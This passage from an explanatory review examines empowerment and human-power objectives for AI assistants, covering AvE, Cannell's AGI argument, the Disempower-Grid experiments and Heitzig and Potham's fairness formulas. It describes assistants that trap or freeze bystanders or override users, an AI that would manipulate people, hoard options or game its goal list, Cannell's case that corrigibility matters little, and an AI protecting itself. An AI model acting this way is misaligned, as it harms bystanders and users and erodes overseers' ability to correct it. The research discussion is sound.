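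The substitutes also leave out part of what the laws cover. A painful injury that doesn't disable someone barely changes their empowerment. Influence differs from obedience, because a robot that always turns left when told to turn right is as easy to influence as one that obeys.

Guckelsberger and colleagues gave their game companion a similar objective, but it measured the companion's influence on the player instead of the player's influence on the companion. This change would be dangerous in a capable AI because it would reward the AI for manipulating people.

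### Assistants that don't guess goals

Most assistive AI systems try to infer a person's goal and then help with it. This can go wrong if the system has a poor model of how people behave. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for human empowerment to ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, a robot might open two doors without knowing which one a person needs, because this lets the person reach more places.

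Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the program uses a simpler measure. It simulates the person acting at random and measures how widely the final states vary. This can rank situations differently from empowerment. If someone can end up at only two places ten metres apart, the variance of their position is 25 and their empowerment is one bit. If they can end up at any of 11 places one metre apart over the same distance, the variance falls to 10 but their empowerment rises to 3.46 bits. Random movement also raises the variance even when the person doesn't control it, so a person on the spinning plate would score well.

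One test was a moon-landing game in which a person shared the controls with an AI copilot. The copilot helped people land, usually by steadying the craft, when human empowerment was given a suitable weight. If the weight was too high, it overrode them and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go in many directions. Du and colleagues believe theirs was the first method based on empowerment to help real users. They accept that it can't outperform an assistant that knows the person's goal.

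In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) made the approach practical for more complicated environments. Their assistant learns compact descriptions of states and actions by telling apart futures that followed and futures that did not. They prove that these descriptions estimate a quantity similar to empowerment, which the assistant then tries to increase. Their method did better than earlier ones on artificial benchmarks and worked in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. The game has far more states than a small grid, but it still has one assistant helping one partner, and the options the assistant creates are mostly useful.

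### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, proposes the same objective for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as people in general. He argues that a safe AGI doesn't need a detailed model of human values, only the aim of empowering people. At least one of four statements, he claims, must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do *not* all tend to seek empowerment.
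2. Rewarding an AGI for approximate empowerment would *not* be useful.
3. An AGI will *not* learn models of itself and others.
4. An altruistic AGI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell rejects the first three, which leaves the fourth. He thinks the first is obviously false. He infers from this that the second is false too, because if nearly every goal calls for empowerment, an approximation of it should be useful in training. He rejects the third because an AGI would need a model of the world that included itself and other people.

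The third statement is the easiest to reject. The first is harder to reject because Tarsney's proof limits what we can predict about agents with unknown goals. Rejecting the second also takes a further step, because something can be useful to an agent without being a good reward for training it.

Even if the other three claims in Cannell's list are false, the fourth doesn't follow. A reader asked why all four couldn't be false, and nothing in the list rules this out. It might still be hard to train an AGI with a good model of people to care about their control instead of its own. If the difference between an altruistic AGI and a selfish one really were that small, a mistake about whose empowerment to measure could also turn the first into the second.

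Another reader doubted that an AGI would have a clear enough concept of empowerment to apply in unfamiliar situations. For example, he had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He suggested that researchers write down the formula for empowerment themselves and train the AGI on many examples of it.

Cannell also has to show that empowering people would be good for them. He argues that the more a person cares about the distant future, the closer the best plan for achieving their goals is to the plan that most empowers them. He therefore sees little need for an AI to be corrigible, that is, to let people correct it or switch it off. He thinks corrigibility matters only if the AI has the wrong goal.

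This makes any error in the goal more dangerous, and Cannell accepts that such an error would be hard to spot from outside. An altruistic AGI would at first gather power for itself to help people, so it would speak and act much like a selfish one. He suggests testing systems in closed simulations and examining how they work internally.

### People don't only want options

People often give up options to get something they value. Suppose someone's savings double every ten years, and they want to spend £1,000 on a holiday. In 50 years the money would be worth £32,000, so an AI that maximises their options over 50 years would oppose the holiday, this year and every year for the rest of their life.

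Charlie Steiner, another reader, compares this objective to an ocean into which many rivers flow. People start with different aims, but the AI would prefer all of them to want power, because people with other aims might use up their power pursuing them. Cannell replies that the AI could use a learned model of human values for the near future and empowerment for the long term, which is why his title includes "almost". He thinks near-term values are easier to learn. But the AI then has to learn some human values, and someone has to decide where the near future ends. The AI behaves like the hovering copilot if the cut-off is too early, and hoards if it is too late.

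Cannell says the hovering resulted from badly chosen settings and a game with a very short horizon. He argues that with limited fuel and years of life after landing, the empowering choice would be to land. This is plausible, but it means the same formula can help or obstruct someone depending on a number the designer chooses.

People sometimes give up options on purpose. Readers mentioned protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and people who decide to end their lives. Cannell agrees that an AI maximising one person's empowerment would always oppose that person's death. He counts this in its favour because he expects any well-aligned AI to prevent suicide, which usually results from suffering that could be relieved. Another reader pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and argued that it is sometimes the right choice.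 The objection also applies to less drastic choices, because an AI that maximises empowerment opposes even a small, deliberate loss of options.

An AI can also increase people's control against their wishes. One reader imagined it forcing a person to sit at a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action would have a different, enormous effect, so the person's empowerment would be very high, but they couldn't bring about anything they wanted. Cannell's post discusses a related problem, in which an agent inflates its score by acting on something that repeats its actions back to it, such as a mirror. He suggests measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world instead of on its sensors. This doesn't solve the problem of the box, because the box does change the state of the world.

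Cannell argues that an AI wouldn't change people's personalities to make them want more power, because it must preserve their identity and could gather wealth more efficiently itself. Steiner answers that the AI would keep only as much of the original person as it needed to pass whatever test of identity it had.

An experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell cites as early evidence for his proposal, produced a small example of unwanted help. An assistant in a grid world was rewarded for the number of states a leader could reach. When the assistant looked far enough ahead, it opened a door for the leader and moved out of the way of a tunnel that led to a large reward. When it did not look as far ahead, it blocked the tunnel because the leader would have had fewer options inside.

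### What happens to bystanders

An assistant can also empower one person at the expense of another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests this in a set of grid worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each contains a user, a bystander and an assistant that is rewarded only for the user's control. The two simulated people plan routes to their goals and earn separate rewards. They can stand on the same goal square, so both can succeed. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal.

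The researchers trained assistants on four objectives:

| Objective | What the assistant tries to increase |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Mutual information between the user's actions and later position |
| AvE proxy | Variance of the user's final states |
| Discrete choice | Number of states the user can reach |
| Entropic choice | Entropy of the user's final state |

All four assume that the user acts at random. Yang and colleagues' empowerment estimate is a lower bound on the user's potential empowerment. They describe it as a lower bound on the user's effective empowerment, but this isn't always true, because a user who always walks straight to the same goal has an effective empowerment of about zero, less than that of a random walker.

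They first examined four grids, which differed in what the assistant could do. In the first, it could push and pull boxes next to it. It freed the user from a corner by pushing a box to the right, which trapped the bystander in a hallway. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much, and the assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reason to do either. In the second grid, where it could push but not pull, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much.

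In the other two grids, the assistant had no body and could move any box. In one of these, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more often during training. A frozen bystander can't interfere with the user, so the assistant had the same motive to exclude people as an agent that seeks its own empowerment. In all four grids, the bystander's loss of control was statistically significant under every objective.

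The researchers then moved the key and the goals in the first grid to make 110 versions. The assistant trained on empowerment reduced the bystander's control in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. The bystander lost control even when the two people had different goals, which suggests that the layout caused the loss, rather than a conflict over what they wanted.

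These grids were designed to make the problem likely. The user started out trapped, and the assistant could block a narrow passage that the bystander needed. A later version of the paper uses 400 generated layouts and adds an assistant that helps the user reach a particular goal. Across the test conditions, the bystander lost control in 27–56% of layouts with the empowerment assistant and in 49–96% with the goal-directed one.

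The first version of the paper attributes disempowerment to objectives that ignore people's goals, but in the new comparison, an assistant that pursued the user's goal harmed bystanders more often than one rewarded for empowering the user. Both assistants cause harm because they serve one person and give no weight to anyone else. The program that generates the layouts also looks for places where boxes can trap the user, so the percentages are not estimates for homes or hospitals.

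The later version includes a theorem about when the bystander loses control overall. Suppose closing a passage takes two bits of control from the bystander, and the assistant closes one in an extra 30% of episodes compared with a reference assistant. The bystander then loses an average of 0.6 bits per episode, and is worse off unless the assistant's other actions give back at least that much. The theorem can be used to help measure the harm, but not to predict how often an assistant will close passages.

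A simple remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's control in 52% of the 106 harmful versions of the first grid and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment. That loss may be acceptable in a hospital corridor, where a robot shouldn't trap a patient to save a nurse a few seconds. The remedy becomes harder to apply as the number of people grows, because the assistant needs information about what each of them can do.

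### Adding up power across people

A sum can still favour giving one person a great deal of power and another very little. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that limits such trades. They also replace empowerment with a measure based on goals. For each goal g that a person might have, the AI estimates C(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is

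I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Someone who can choose between k goals and achieve any of them with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable choices count for more. A panel with two buttons, each with a different certain result, gives its user one bit of power. If each button instead has two equally likely results that the other button can't produce, there are four possible goals, each achievable with probability 1/2, and the user has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits of power. Empowerment is one bit in both cases.

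The AI needs a model of how people act when they have each possible goal, but it doesn't guess which goal a person actually has. In the 2025 proposal, this model allows for habits, social norms and mistakes. It also assumes that people expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. This assumption isn't meant to be realistic, but it gives the AI a reason to promise things like labelling its buttons correctly or responding to a spoken command in a fixed way, because people can then rely on its help when they plan.

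Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from explicit requirements. The AI combines the power of everyone involved as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours equality. The 2025 paper suggests ξ = 1, which gives these values for a user and a bystander:

| User's power | Bystander's power | Simple sum | Combined power P |
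|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 | 2.00 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 6 | 0.91 |
| 9 bits | 1 bit | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1.00 |

Two people with 2 bits each score higher than one with 9 bits and another with 1, although they have far fewer bits in total. If both start with 3 bits and one loses a bit, no finite gain for the other can make up for it. An AI using this formula would have a strong reason to step aside instead of trapping the bystander.

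The formula works for a fixed group of people, so designers must decide whom to include. Adding a third person with 3 bits of power to the first row would lower P from 2.00 to 1.42, even though nobody would lose any power. If the AI could influence how many people the formula counted, it would have a reason to prevent births.

The objective also covers the future. The AI turns low values of P into large penalties, adds up the penalties over time, counting later ones less, and averages the totals over possible futures. At a single moment, P = 4 has a penalty of 1/16 and P = 0 has a penalty of 1, so an even chance of either has an average penalty of (1/16 + 1)/2 = 0.53. A certain P of 2 has a penalty of only 0.25, so the AI prefers it. This makes the AI cautious about gambles that could leave people powerless.

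### Why the maximisation is soft

An AI that always takes the highest-scoring action will exploit any error in its score. Heitzig and Potham therefore have their AI choose actions at random, with better actions more likely. In the 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to its expected penalty raised to the power −β. If one action has twice the expected penalty of another, it is 1/2 as likely when β = 1 and 1/32 as likely when β = 5.

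Soft choice reduces the pressure to exploit small errors, but it also means the AI will sometimes take a worse action. If β is 5 and the AI faces this choice 100 times, it has a 95% chance of taking the worse action at least once, which matters most if the action is irreversible. An action with 100 times the penalty of another would be 10 billion times less likely, so the main danger is a disaster whose penalty the AI badly underestimates, an error that soft choice can't correct.

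Most of the support for the proposal is theoretical. From an analysis of simplified situations, Heitzig and Potham expect the objective to lead an AI to communicate clearly, follow orders, accept correction, avoid irreversible changes and share resources fairly. The AI would also protect itself, as far as this helped it to preserve human power. The 2026 paper leaves methods for estimating the quantities at scale, and tests of whether the approach works, to a companion paper. Heitzig and Potham say the objective might be beneficial, and safer than one that maximises utility directly.

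### Influence without success

Heitzig also worked with Jaime Ruiz-Serra and Tomáš Gavenčiak on *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which connects the two measures of control through an intermediate quantity called goal revelation. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that then happens, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching.

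The central theorem is that a person's power sets a minimum for goal revelation, and goal revelation can't exceed empowerment. If people can reliably achieve many different goals, their empowerment must therefore be high. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that they can reliably achieve many different goals. Suppose a panel has four buttons, and its user may want to boil water, open a door, turn on a light or play music.

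| Panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button does what its label promises | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Each button does what the next label promises | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| The buttons set 1,024 patterns on a screen and nothing else | 10 bits | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the user trusts the labels and, on the third panel, has no reason to choose one pattern over another. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment would install the third panel. One that maximised goal revelation would rate the first and second equally. Only a measure of whether people achieve their goals identifies the panel that works. The three measures also disagreed in randomly generated one-step environments that excluded both of these failures. They were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

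Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor how much power the users of a deployed system keep. It compares how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. If they succeed 80% of the time and chance would give 25%, their goal revelation is at least 0.96 bits. Someone still has to record what the users wanted and judge whether they got it, and empowerment was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

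A measure based on goals has its own weakness, because its score depends on which goals are on the list. An AI that could influence the list might add easy goals instead of helping people with difficult ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave this problem to another paper and don't claim that any of the three quantities would be a safe objective by itself.
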